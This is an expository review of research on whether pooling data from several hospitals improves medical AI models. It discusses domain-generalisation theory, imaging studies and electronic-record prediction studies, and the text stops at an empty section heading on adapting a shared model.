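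Blanchard and colleagues bound only the error averaged over new sites. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many sites a model must be trained on to have acceptable error at almost every new site. They mainly assume that some model of the chosen type has an acceptable error, say below 30%, at every site. Their only assumption about how the sites are related is that training and new sites are random draws from the same population.

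A modest number of sites can be enough because a model that fails often is unlikely to pass many random checks. If it fails at a fifth of all hospitals, the chance that it does well at ten hospitals picked at random is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But training searches through many possible models, and one of them may pass by luck. Dwork and colleagues account for this with the domain shattering dimension, a number that is larger when the available models can succeed and fail on more combinations of sites. It is 1 if all the sites are similar enough. The share of new sites where the model fails shrinks roughly in proportion to this dimension divided by the number of training sites. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general.

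This guarantee applies to a model chosen to minimize the error at its worst training site, which ordinary training does not do. In their example, one model has an error of 0.3 at every site, and another has an error of 0 at half the sites and 0.5 at the rest. Ordinary training picks the second model because its average error is lower (0.25), even though it is no better than guessing at half the sites.

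Other recent work makes stronger assumptions about how sites may differ. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that the standard way to obtain a guarantee for new sites fails when sites can differ in any way. It can work if, for instance, the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution at every site.

Wang and colleagues likewise treat unrestricted generalisation as infeasible. They argue that earlier bounds treat a collection of sites much like a collection of cases, and so don't explain why generalising to new sites is harder than generalising to new cases. Their own bound depends on the geometry of the features that the model extracts and on how much any site can differ from the average one. They measure this difference with a number C, which is 1 if all sites are identical, and the guarantee weakens as C grows. If the average hospital takes half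 its X-rays with portable machines, a hospital that takes 80% with them would give C = 1.36, and one that takes all of them with portable machines would give C = 2. The theory also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same at every site, so it leaves out differences in labelling and treatment.

### How many hospitals does it take to expose an artefact?

In the artefact example, two hospitals were enough because there was only one artefact and it reversed between them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a more general version with many artefacts. As in the example, the label is +1 or −1, the disease features relate to it in the same way everywhere, and the strength of each artefact varies by site. They assume unlimited data from each training site, so any failure is due to the method, not a shortage of cases.

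Invariant risk minimisation is a domain generalisation method, which means it uses site labels to favour patterns that hold at every training site. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best at every training site. In principle this can succeed where ordinary pooling fails. With artefact strengths of 1 and 0.5, ordinary training kept the artefact at a weight of 0.71. But the best weight is 1 at one hospital and 0.5 at the other, so a method that requires the same weight at both has to drop the artefact. If the strength is 1 at both hospitals, nothing in the data can reveal the artefact.

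Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the method removes the artefacts if there are more training sites than independent artefacts, apart from certain coincidences. The model still relies on artefacts if there are as many of them as sites, or more. Removing fifty artefacts would therefore require at least 51 hospitals. They expect real data such as images to have far more artefacts than training sites.

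Data from another hospital can expose a misleading pattern that holds at the others. Suppose a scan marker predicts disease with strength 1 at hospital A and 0 at B, while a brightness setting predicts it with strength 0 at A and 1 at B. Neither predicts disease at both hospitals, but their sum predicts it equally well at both, so it looks like a stable sign of disease. A model that uses the sum along with the disease signal scores 89% at A and B, compared with 84% for the disease signal alone. At a new hospital where both associations are reversed, it scores 50%. Training on a third hospital would expose the problem unless its two strengths added up to 1.

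For non-linear models such as neural networks, the number of sites no longer gives a guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that does not use the artefacts on almost all the training data but relies on them at any site sufficiently different from the training sites. It scores almost the same on the training objective as a model that never uses them. The method is safe only if the training sites roughly cover the range of possible sites, and in that case ordinary pooled training should work about as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports a case in which a version of the method fails even with infinitely many training sites and does worse at new sites than ordinary training.

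### Using the bounds in practice

A hospital group can't use these results to calculate how many members it needs. The bounds from Blanchard and colleagues and from Dwork and colleagues contain constants that are unspecified or very loose, and nobody knows the domain shattering dimension of a neural network across real hospitals. A group also can't count its artefacts in advance, because the dangerous ones are usually those nobody has noticed.

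Ben-David and colleagues give a bound whose terms look easier to measure, but one of them, λ, depends on labels from the target hospital. They observe that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would not need to use a model trained elsewhere. They treat λ as negligible for product reviews, where words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware. This assumption is risky for hospitals, because differences in labelling or treatment increase λ and do not show up in unlabelled data.

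The disagreement gap has the opposite problem, because it can be large when nothing important has changed. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sites apart. For chest X-rays, such a classifier is almost always right. The estimated gap is then close to its maximum of 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 100%. The estimate is the same whether the classifier detects a harmless difference in image borders or a serious difference in how fluid appears.

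Results that treat hospitals as random draws also depend on how the group formed. Ten university hospitals that already work together, perhaps with the same record software, are not a random sample of all hospitals. Having data from ten of them is little evidence of how a model will perform at a rural clinic, and adding more hospitals like them will not remove an artefact that they all share.

Except for the lower bounds, these results are upper limits on error, so a higher limit for one training set does not prove that it will produce a worse model. The results may still help to rank candidate partners. Ben-David and colleagues' experiments had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, but the estimated distance between product categories tracked the loss from training on one category and testing on another.

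## What do comparisons in medical imaging show?

Theory can't predict how much a particular group of hospitals will gain from pooling their data, so it has to be measured. An ideal experiment would train a pooled model and a single-hospital model on the same number of cases, then test both at a hospital that supplied data to neither. Imaging studies rarely meet both conditions. The pooled model was often trained on more cases, or on cases from the test hospital.

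Models trained on pooled data mostly do better than single-institution models when they have more training cases. With the same number of cases, the gain is usually small or absent. Altering the training images sometimes helps as much as adding data from more hospitals.

### More hospitals and more cases

Some of the clearest gains appear in outlining organs on CT scans, a routine step in planning radiotherapy. *Generalization vs. Specificity* (2020), a study by the radiotherapy equipment maker Varian Medical Systems, compared three models at each of four clinics. The first was trained only on the clinic's own patients, and the second on patients from all four clinics. The third, called the third-party model, was trained on patients from the other three clinics, so it was the only one tested at a clinic that contributed none of its training data.

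For the bladder, rectum and uterus in women, the four-clinic model beat the local model at every clinic. The average Dice score rose from 0.63 to 0.79 at an Indian clinic that supplied scans of only seven patients, and from 0.73 to 0.76 at a North American clinic that supplied 92 CT scans, most of the ordinary CT scans in the dataset. At the Indian clinic, the third-party model, trained without the clinic's own scans, was not significantly worse than the four-clinic model, so a clinic with few patients might gain nearly as much from an outside model as from joining the group. At the North American clinic, the third-party model did worse than the local one. Without that clinic's scans, the training set consisted mainly of cone-beam CT, a different type of scan.

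The study also trained four-clinic models on fewer patients to test whether the gain came from more diverse data or from more data. For these organs, local and four-clinic models trained on similar numbers of scans showed no clear difference, so most of the gain probably came from the extra data.

For breasts, however, the four-clinic model matched or outperformed the local models even at similar training sizes, while third-party models often did worse than local ones. Breast size varies more between populations than the shape of the heart or bladder does, and in this study the American and British patients had larger breasts on average than the Italian and French ones. A model trained without patients from a similar population lacked comparable examples.

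*Test-Time Domain Generalization via Universe Learning* (2025) tests methods for outlining structures in retinal photographs and images of polyps. It reports that every method was less accurate after training on one source than on several. Using several sources normally also means training on more images, which may explain the difference.

A small amount of outside data improved an ultrasound model's performance at the hospitals that supplied the data. Wu, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Generalizability and Performance of an Ultrasound Deep Learning Model*, started with a model trained at one centre in London, Ontario. The model checks for lung sliding, the visible movement of the lung's lining during breathing, whose absence can mean a collapsed lung. On 641 clips from hospitals in Edmonton, Ottawa and Santiago, it flagged 91.7% of the clips without sliding, but correctly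 identified sliding in only 74.1% of the clips that showed it.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a third of the outside clips. On the remaining clips, it still flagged 91.7% of those without sliding and now cleared 81.7% of those with it. Performance at the original hospital barely changed. The share correctly cleared rose from 86.8% to 89.1%, and the share correctly flagged fell from 94.9% to 94.2%. The test clips came from the same three outside hospitals as the fine-tuning clips, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would perform at a fourth. More data didn't always help, since in repeated trials, fine-tuning on half of the clips lowered the share of clips without sliding that the model flagged. There were only 84 such clips, so a few errors could have a large effect.

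### Six sites or one, with 20 people each

Tractography uses MRI measurements of how water diffuses in the brain to trace bundles of nerve fibres. In *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their model on 20 people from a single site and another on the same number of people from six sites, including that one. The table gives Dice scores as percentages.

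| Test subjects | Trained on site 1 | Trained on six sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (8 people) | 62.0 | 63.7 | 1.7 |
| Sites 2 to 6 (20 people) | 63.1 | 64.9 | 1.8 |

The six-site model's gain of 1.8 points at sites 2 to 6 may not be a benefit of diversity, because the model had trained on other people from those sites. The single-site model also did slightly better at those sites than at its own, so it had no visible loss that more diverse data could have reduced. And the six-site model had almost the same advantage at site 1, where the single-site model should have been strongest.

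Domain shift is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Varied training data may have helped the model everywhere, or the 20 people in the six-site group may have been more useful examples. The experiment compared only one random selection of people from each source, and Dice scores typically varied by two or three points from person to person. Yang and colleagues also converted the raw MRI signals into a common mathematical form before training, which reduces the effect of different scanning protocols, so the extra sites may have added less variation.

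### Can augmentation replace other hospitals?

Data augmentation randomly changes training images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or adjusting their brightness. If a new hospital's images differ mainly in these ways, augmentation can make a model robust to the differences without using any images from that hospital. It can't add kinds of patients or labelling practices that are missing from the training data.

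In *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2021) tested whether augmentation could substitute for training data from more hospitals. Their models outlined the heart's left ventricle on MRI scans taken after an injection of contrast agent. The scans came from four hospitals, one in Dijon, one in Shanghai and two in Barcelona, which used three makes of scanner. Each training set contained 42 to 44 people from one, two, three or all four hospitals.

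Adding hospitals raised the average Dice score and made it less variable when models were trained without augmentation. It brought no further gain with augmentation, even though the test set included hospitals that had contributed training cases, which should have favoured the pooled models. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues conclude that suitable techniques can remove the need for large multi-centre datasets.

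Their other results support that conclusion less strongly. The table shows Dice scores for models trained on Dijon scans alone and for models trained on Dijon scans plus some from the hospital where they were tested.

| Test hospital | Dijon only, no augmentation | Dijon only, augmentation | Dijon plus test hospital, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijon | 0.85 | 0.78 | – |
| Shanghai | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
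| Sant Pau, Barcelona | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Vall d'Hebron, Barcelona | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Augmentation greatly improved the Dijon model elsewhere, but adding local scans raised the score by a further 0.17 to 0.20. This shows that augmentation left much of the loss in place, though because these models were trained with local labels, they don't show what pooling would achieve at a hospital outside the group. The gain is hard to reconcile with the result that adding hospitals brought no improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that the four-hospital training set had only 11 people from each hospital, while the models in the last column used all the available training scans from both hospitals.

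Augmentation also lowered the score at Dijon, from 0.85 to 0.78. The changes to brightness, blur and noise caused the drop, because rotation, rescaling and other spatial changes alone had raised the score to 0.88. A hospital that wants a model only for its own patients might reasonably leave out the changes to brightness, blur and noise.

The augmentation also relied on information from the other hospitals. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues chose the rescaling range from the smallest and largest pixel sizes in the whole dataset, 0.75 and 1.88 mm. Dijon's pixels ranged from 1.37 to 1.88 mm, and the 0.75 mm minimum came from Shanghai. A team with only Dijon's scans would have had to guess how far to rescale them. However, hospitals can share scanner settings much more easily than patients' images.

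In pathology, the Camelyon17 task in *WILDS* shows that a model trained on data from three hospitals may still be much less accurate at others. Models learn to detect tumour tissue in small patches cut from images of lymph-node slides from three hospitals, and are then applied to slides from two others. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a run of the standard method in which accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. Without a single-site model for comparison, these figures don't measure how much pooling helped.

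The gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals, because the held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches. The 302,436 training patches also come from only 30 slides, ten from each hospital, so they vary far less than patches from 302,436 different patients would.

*WILDS* cites earlier work that identified staining differences as the main source of variation in the dataset. In that work, augmentation that imitated different stains closed the accuracy gap on another version of the same slides. Augmentation seems most useful when researchers know what differs between hospitals and can simulate it.

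### No gain from pooling in glaucoma detection

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, came closer to the ideal experiment and found no reliable gain from pooling. Their models detected glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye from three public datasets: ACRIMA (705 images), ORIGA (650) and RIM-ONE DL (485). They held out each dataset in turn, trained models on the other two separately and together, and tested them on all the held-out images. They used five neural networks and ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, which control the data splits and other random choices in training.

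The average AUC on the left-out dataset was 0.702 for models trained on one dataset and 0.695 for models trained on two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.036 to 0.023, which is consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm from training on a second dataset.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a pool that was only as large as the smaller of the two single-dataset training sets (about 340 to 450 images). They sampled randomly from each dataset, keeping the proportions of diseased and healthy eyes. The AUC was 0.712, a gain of 0.010 over training on one dataset (confidence interval for the gain, −0.004 to 0.025). Neither pool met the standard they had set in advance, which was a gain of at least 0.02 with an interval that excluded zero.

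The averages conceal large differences between the left-out datasets:

| Left-out dataset | Weaker single source | Stronger single source | Both sources, all images | Both sources, size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.635 (RIM-ONE DL) | 0.742 (ORIGA) | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| ORIGA | 0.702 (ACRIMA) | 0.716 (RIM-ONE DL) | 0.717 | 0.741 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.660 (ACRIMA) | 0.758 (ORIGA) | 0.671 | 0.665 |

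With all images included, the pooled models did better than models trained on the weaker source by an average of 0.034 and worse than those trained on the stronger source by 0.048, compared within each network and run. Pooling therefore has some value for a hospital without labelled images of its own, which can't tell which of two outside models will suit it better. A pooled model reduces the harm from choosing the worse one.

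The exception that most needs explaining is RIM-ONE DL, where adding ACRIMA to ORIGA removed almost all of ORIGA's advantage. One possible reason is that glaucoma accounts for 56% of ACRIMA's images but 26% of ORIGA's, and the two datasets have distinctive colours. A model trained on both can therefore improve its training score by recognising ACRIMA images and predicting glaucoma more often for them. The size-matched gain was largest where the two sources had the most similar glaucoma prevalence and negative where they differed most. But this pattern rests on only three combinations, and Rahman and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

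Adjusting the colours worked better than adding a dataset. The most successful method separates each image into one channel for lightness and two for colour, then shifts and scales each channel to match the average and spread typical of the training dataset. Suppose the typical lightness is 60 with a standard deviation of 15, and a new photograph has an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 10. A pixel with a lightness of 50 is one standard deviation above the photograph's average, so it becomes 75, one standard deviation above the typical value. The method needs no labels or other images from the new hospital.

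This raised the AUC of single-dataset models on other datasets from 0.702 to 0.755, with almost no change on new images from the training dataset. Strong colour augmentation, which randomly varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue during training, gave 0.754. Equalising the average levels of red, green and blue gave 0.696, slightly worse than no correction. In the cardiac study, matching each new image's brightness distribution to that of the training images raised the score at Shanghai but lowered it at Vall d'Hebron.

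The successful colour methods removed only about a quarter of the loss between datasets. The rest could come from differences in patients, labels or cropping. Rahman and colleagues didn't combine colour correction with pooling, so it is unknown whether a second dataset would help after its colours had been adjusted.

A fourth dataset, G1020, shows that pooling can fail for reasons other than domain shift. Every model scored close to 0.5 on it, whether trained on one dataset or two. Models trained on G1020 reached only 0.523 on new images from the same dataset. Either the cropped photographs don't show what the labels depend on, or models trained this way couldn't detect it.

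The glaucoma study is too small to settle the general question. Each pool combined only two sources, and the datasets were small and used different labelling rules. One of the single sources, RIM-ONE DL, itself combined images from three Spanish hospitals, so the comparison was not strictly between one hospital and several. The confidence intervals reflect only the variation among three training runs evaluated on the same test images, and three other datasets could give a different result.

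### Why the results differ

Pooling helps less when hospitals use similar equipment and the single-site model already has many training cases. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* (Netzer, Eith and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a model that detects prostate cancer on MRI. The original model trained on 806 examinations from one institution. Adding 204 from a second institution did not improve performance on 682 new examinations from the first institution or 140 from the second. The number of training cases affected performance more than scanner variety or the second institution's data did. All the scanners came from one manufacturer, so the result may not apply to more varied equipment.

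Netzer and colleagues then tested the 806-case model at a third institution, in Düsseldorf. Its AUC was 0.80 there and 0.87 at its home institution in Heidelberg, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with thresholds set to find at least 90% of significant cancers, the model correctly cleared 50% of patients without such cancers in Düsseldorf and 71% in Heidelberg, a statistically significant difference. A single-site model can therefore transfer fairly well and still leave room for improvement.

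Consistent labels also make pooling more useful. In *Generalization vs. Specificity*, one group of specialists drew or checked the outlines for the female patients, but the outlines for the male pelvis came from the hospitals. For these male patients, local models beat the four-clinic model when both had the same number of training patients. With all the data, the two smallest clinics still did best with third-party models, which had about 140 training patients, compared with 14 and 17 for the local models. The local model did best at a clinic with 38 training patients, which may define the ends of the rectum differently from the others. As in the averaging example, the clinics with the fewest cases had the most to gain from outside data.

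In *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026), models did reasonably well on new cases from their training sites but worse at a site left out of training. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn how each training hospital outlines lesions without learning a good general idea of where a lesion ends. Its proposed method reduced the gap by treating each drawn outline as an imperfect version of a hidden consensus outline. Combining data can also reduce accuracy at a participating hospital. According to a published reviewer's report on *Machine Learning Algorithm Accuracy Using Single- versus Multi-Institutional Image Data*, models that classified prostate lesions did significantly better on one institution's images after training on that institution's data alone than after training on combined data.

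Models can lose little accuracy at new centres when labels and equipment are consistent. Lau, Szyjut and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms*, collected 645 X-ray images of the heart's arteries from five centres that used the same type of X-ray system. Three specialists labelled the images after agreeing on common rules. The best model had a Dice score of 0.456 on new patients from its training centres. In a leave-one-site-out test, its average score at the excluded centres was 0.467.

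The two figures come from different test images, so they don't prove that nothing was lost. The number of training images also varied greatly depending on which centre was excluded. Excluding the largest centre removed 366 images and left only 279 for training, and the score at that centre was 0.380. Lau and colleagues can't say how much of that low score came from the centre and how much from the smaller training set. The smaller set probably explains part of it, because accuracy was still rising with more training data in their other experiments.

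Easy training data can make transfer worse, because a model can score well without learning the signs of disease that matter elsewhere. In the glaucoma study, models trained on ACRIMA reached an AUC of 0.998 on new images from that dataset but 0.681 on the other two datasets. Models trained on ORIGA, a harder dataset, reached only 0.808 on new ORIGA images but 0.750 on the other two, the best transfer of the three. Other differences could also explain this, including how Rahman and colleagues cropped the ORIGA images. A patient's two eyes may also be split between ACRIMA's training and test sets, which would inflate the 0.998.

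Some apparent differences between sites are really differences in case mix. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) trained models to outline old strokes in two datasets and tested each model on the other dataset. Transfer was worse in one direction, but when the comparison used lesions of similar size from both datasets, the Dice scores (0.63 and 0.66) did not differ significantly. The study also found that models trained on small lesions generalised poorly. For a task like this, adding data from a second hospital with the same range of lesion sizes may help less than adding a wider range of patients from the first.

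## What happens when hospitals pool patient records?

Pooling patient records often improves predictions. Among the hospitals that pool their records, small ones gain a lot, while those that already have many thousands of cases gain very little. At a hospital outside the group, a pooled model usually ranks patients by risk about as well as the best single-source model would. The predicted risks can still be too high or too low for a particular hospital, which then has to correct them using its own patients' data. The pooled models in these studies mostly had more training cases than the single-source ones, so the results show what hospitals gain by combining records but not how much of that gain comes from diversity rather than from the extra cases.

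### Hospitals outside the group

In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) ran an early test on eICU, a public database of intensive care records from US hospitals in a remote-monitoring programme. They used the 46 hospitals with at least 500 stays (50,106 in total), trained one model on half the hospitals and tested it separately at each of the others. The model was a logistic regression that used mainly vital signs and laboratory results up to the end of the first day to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital.

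The AUC was 0.854 in cross-validation. At the new hospitals it averaged slightly less and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. Calibration also varied widely, from 56 to 143 actual deaths for every 100 the model predicted.

Johnson and colleagues then checked whether a new hospital would do better with its own model. At the largest of the new hospitals, they trained local models on increasing numbers of its patients and tested them on 500 others. The local model's AUC started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 with 2,400 patients. The shared model scored 0.849 on the same test patients, although it was trained only on data from other hospitals. Two more hospitals showed a similar pattern. The local models were still improving when there were no more patients to add. Hospitals in one monitoring programme may also keep more similar records than unrelated hospitals do.

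Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, combined databases from three countries, with 334,812 intensive care stays in total. The data came from hospitals in Amsterdam, Bern and Boston and from eICU, which they treated as one source although it covers 208 hospitals. They trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care, sepsis and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. AUC fell by up to 0.21 when models were tested on a source they had not been trained on. The largest drop was for a kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam, which had an AUC of 0.885 there and 0.675 on eICU.

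The table shows results for one of the three types of network, averaged over the four test databases. An outside source is any database other than the one used for testing.

| Outcome | Worst outside source | Average outside source | Best outside source | Three outside sources pooled | Own data only | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.746 | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
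| Kidney injury | 0.658 | 0.744 | 0.821 | 0.795 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Sepsis | 0.656 | 0.683 | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.774 | 0.796 |

Models trained on all three outside sources had roughly the same AUC as models trained on the best single source. On all four test databases, the pooled models did better than the best single-source models for sepsis and worse for kidney injury.

As in glaucoma detection, pooling means that a hospital without labelled cases doesn't have to guess which source is best. Suppose the Boston hospital had to borrow a kidney injury model. The eICU model would score 0.848 there, the Amsterdam model 0.766 and the Bern model 0.641. A random choice would give 0.752 on average, while the pooled model scored 0.835, 0.013 below the best choice. A source's performance on one outcome is also a poor guide to its performance on another. For patients in Amsterdam, the best outside source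 was eICU for death, Boston for kidney injury and Bern for sepsis.

Differences in the Bern data may partly explain why pooling fell short for kidney injury. A model trained at Bern scored 0.826 on new Bern patients but no more than 0.704 elsewhere, and models trained on the other databases scored at most 0.709 at Bern. Low urine output helps define kidney injury. Bern recorded the rate of urine output directly, while Rockenschaub and colleagues had to calculate it from measured volumes for the other databases, so the label may not mean quite the same thing. Their training objective also gave each database equal weight, so Bern counted as much as eICU despite having about a fifth as many stays. But pooling also fell short when they tested at Bern and trained without Bern patients, so there must be other causes. Five training methods designed to improve transfer did not consistently outperform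 ordinary training.

The pooled models often overestimated risk at the new source, even though Rockenschaub and colleagues had calibrated them on patients from the training sources. Differences in prevalence probably contributed, since kidney injury occurred in 19% of stays in Amsterdam and 42% in Boston.

### Hospitals inside the group

The last two columns of the table show that adding the other three databases to a participating database's own data made almost no difference for death or kidney injury, but raised the average AUC for sepsis from 0.774 to 0.796. Most of that gain came from Amsterdam, which had only 764 stays with sepsis and improved by 0.055. Bern and Boston, with 1,986 and 3,730 sepsis stays, each improved by about 0.015, and eICU, with 5,835, improved by 0.003.

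In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit for participating hospitals. They predicted acute kidney injury after heart surgery using 426 pieces of information about each patient and operation. The training data covered 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals up to February 2020. They tested the models on later operations and also at four hospitals that had supplied no training data. All the models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

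For kidney injury of any severity, the AUC on later patients was 0.770 for the local models and 0.856 for the pooled model. The 0.770 may understate how good the local models were, because it appears to come from ranking patients from all the hospitals together, although a different model scored each hospital's patients. If one hospital's model gives everyone higher scores, its patients without kidney injury can rank above another hospital's patients with it, even when both models rank their own patients well.

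Cao and colleagues also compared the models within each hospital, which avoids this problem. Local models were not the best choice at any of the 23 hospitals tested, for any severity of injury. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a local model, but the pooled model still scored an AUC above 0.80 at four of them. Pooling helped most at the hospitals with the fewest cases and very little at the largest ones. These comparisons use only the AUC estimates, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

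At the four new hospitals, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.882, up from 0.856 in the main test. The increase may only reflect a different mix of patients. Patients at the new hospitals had fewer other illnesses, and 18.6% developed kidney injury, compared with 28.8% of the later patients in the main test. Cao and colleagues had no local models for these hospitals, so the result can't show whether the pooled model was the best available.

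They also varied the number of training hospitals from one to 23, choosing them at random 100 times for each number. AUC was lowest with one hospital and highest with all 23, both on later patients and at the new hospitals. About half of the total gain came with the first four hospitals. Each added hospital also brought more cases, so the comparison did not control for the amount of training data. Because 98% of the patients had surgery at academic hospitals, the results are weak evidence about a network of community hospitals.

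Cao and colleagues also tried a federated method called stacking. Each hospital divides its records into two parts, trains a model on one part and sends that model to a central server, which shares all the models with every hospital. Each hospital then runs all the models on the second part of its records and returns the predictions to the server, along with whether each patient developed kidney injury. The server uses this data to train a final model that combines the separate predictions for a patient into one, and sends it to every hospital. Each hospital trains its own model only once, instead of over many rounds.

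This simpler process lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.03. For predicting any kidney injury, stacking scored 0.826 on later patients and 0.865 at the new hospitals, compared with 0.856 and 0.882 for pooling. Stacking still did better than the local model at all but one of the hospitals that had a local model. For predicting moderate or severe injury, local models did better than stacking at five hospitals.

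The final model may not have been necessary. An average of the hospitals' predictions, weighted by each hospital's number of training cases, scored 0.841 and 0.866 for any kidney injury. Cao and colleagues suggest that simple averaging worked well because the hospitals were fairly similar.

### Large health systems gain much less

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) found in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* that pooling added little at three large health systems, two in Chicago and one in Boston. The systems contributed 22,000, 65,756 and 34,495 intensive care patients, for a total of 122,251. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later outcomes, including death, very low blood pressure and the need for a ventilator.

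The main model, somewhat like a language model, represents a hospital stay as a sequence of events, such as a laboratory result or a transfer between departments, and learns to predict the next event. It also turns each patient's first day into a list of numbers, and a separate logistic regression uses those numbers to predict each outcome. The table compares the mean AUC of this generative model with that of two models that are more conventional.

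| Model type | Trained on own site | Trained on one other site | Trained on all three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Generative model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

Pooling raised the generative model's mean AUC by only 0.006. The trees gained 0.002 on average, and the pooled trees did slightly worse than the local ones at two of the three sites. Each site's AUC had a margin of error of about 0.01, so even the direction of these changes is uncertain.

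The models differed much more in how well they transferred. The generative model scored 0.025 lower when it came from another site, while the trees scored 0.079 lower. One likely reason is that the trees used counts of each kind of event, which depend on how often a hospital orders tests and records measurements. The test may also have favoured the generative model. Burkhart and colleagues describe training the final logistic regressions on "each respective training set", which seems to mean that a model from another site also used labelled patients from the test site. If so, 0.025 is the loss after some local adaptation, and the loss without it could be larger.

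Burkhart and colleagues also varied the amount of local data. When a site had few patients of its own, a federated model trained at the other two sites generally did better than a local one. Local models became competitive at about 3,000 training cases, although the number depended on the site and the measure of accuracy.

Federated training came close to pooling but did not consistently beat local training. In these comparisons, every model saw its training data only once. The standard method, which averages the sites' parameters, scored 0.011 to 0.024 below the pooled model. A variant that smooths the updates from round to round differed from the local models by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008. Another variant, which adjusts the size of each update automatically, did much worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.17 below the pooled model. The standard method's mean AUC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779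 with five and 0.781 with ten, and stayed at 0.781 with 50.

### Why the results differ

The number of local cases explains much of the difference between the two 2026 studies. The heart surgery hospitals averaged about 1,900 training cases each, fewer than Burkhart's local models needed to become competitive. The smallest of Burkhart's three sites had about 15,400. The largest heart surgery hospitals also gained very little, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The eICU hospital whose own model was still behind with 2,400 patients fits this pattern too.

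The number of patients who have the outcome probably matters more than the total number of patients. The average heart surgery hospital had about 470 training cases with kidney injury and only about 42 with the most severe stage, which is very few for a model with 426 inputs. The Amsterdam database had more than 18,000 stays available for sepsis prediction, far above 3,000, but relatively few of those patients had sepsis, and it gained more from pooling than any other database. So a hospital can't use 3,000 as a general threshold for leaving a group.

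The outcome being predicted also affects how useful other hospitals' patients are. The heart surgery study defined kidney injury by the highest level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in the days after the operation. The most important input was the first creatinine measurement after the operation, and the link between early and later levels is probably much the same everywhere. Burkhart's outcomes included treatments such as ventilation, dialysis and drugs to raise blood pressure, which depend partly on each hospital's practices. In the averaging example, the less the hospitals differ, the more local cases a hospital needs before its own estimate becomes the better one.

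The type of model explains less. Cao's models were gradient-boosted trees, but Burkhart's trees gained almost nothing from pooling when they had plenty of local data, so the choice of trees alone can't explain the large gain in heart surgery. Model type matters more when a hospital has to use a model from a single outside site. In that case, the trees lost about three times as much AUC as the generative model.

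A Brazilian study doesn't fit this account. In *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* (2023), Wichmann, Fernandes and colleagues predicted deaths from COVID-19 at 18 unconnected hospitals with an average of about 470 patients each. Training on local data alone gave the best result at 11 of them. The models had only 22 inputs, so they may have needed fewer cases than Cao's. The hospitals may also have differed more from one another. The results for individual hospitals are imprecise because each test used only about 140 patients on average.

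### Pooled records have to share a format

Cao and Burkhart both gave the local models the same inputs as the pooled ones. This removes one possible advantage of local models, because a hospital training its own model can use everything it records, while a pooled model usually depends on information that the member hospitals have in common.

In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) combined 7.5 million test results from four US medical centres to predict which antibiotics would work against a patient's infection. One centre had no vital signs, so the pooled models left them out for all four. Of 677 candidate columns, 610 remained. A hospital joining such a group would therefore need to compare the pooled model with a local model that uses all of its own data, including the columns the group left out.

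Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, turn each event in a patient's record into text, so they don't have to select columns that the databases share. A laboratory result becomes a short string with the test's name, its value and other details, which allows hospitals to use different codes and table layouts. They applied this method to seven databases from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Using a language model to translate Dutch and German words into English worked more reliably than training a multilingual model on the original languages. The pooled model did better than models trained on single databases and better than pooled models that used manually matched variables. The test patients came from the same seven databases, so the comparison supports pooling for participating hospitals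 but doesn't test whether it helps at new ones.

### Adapting a shared model to one hospital

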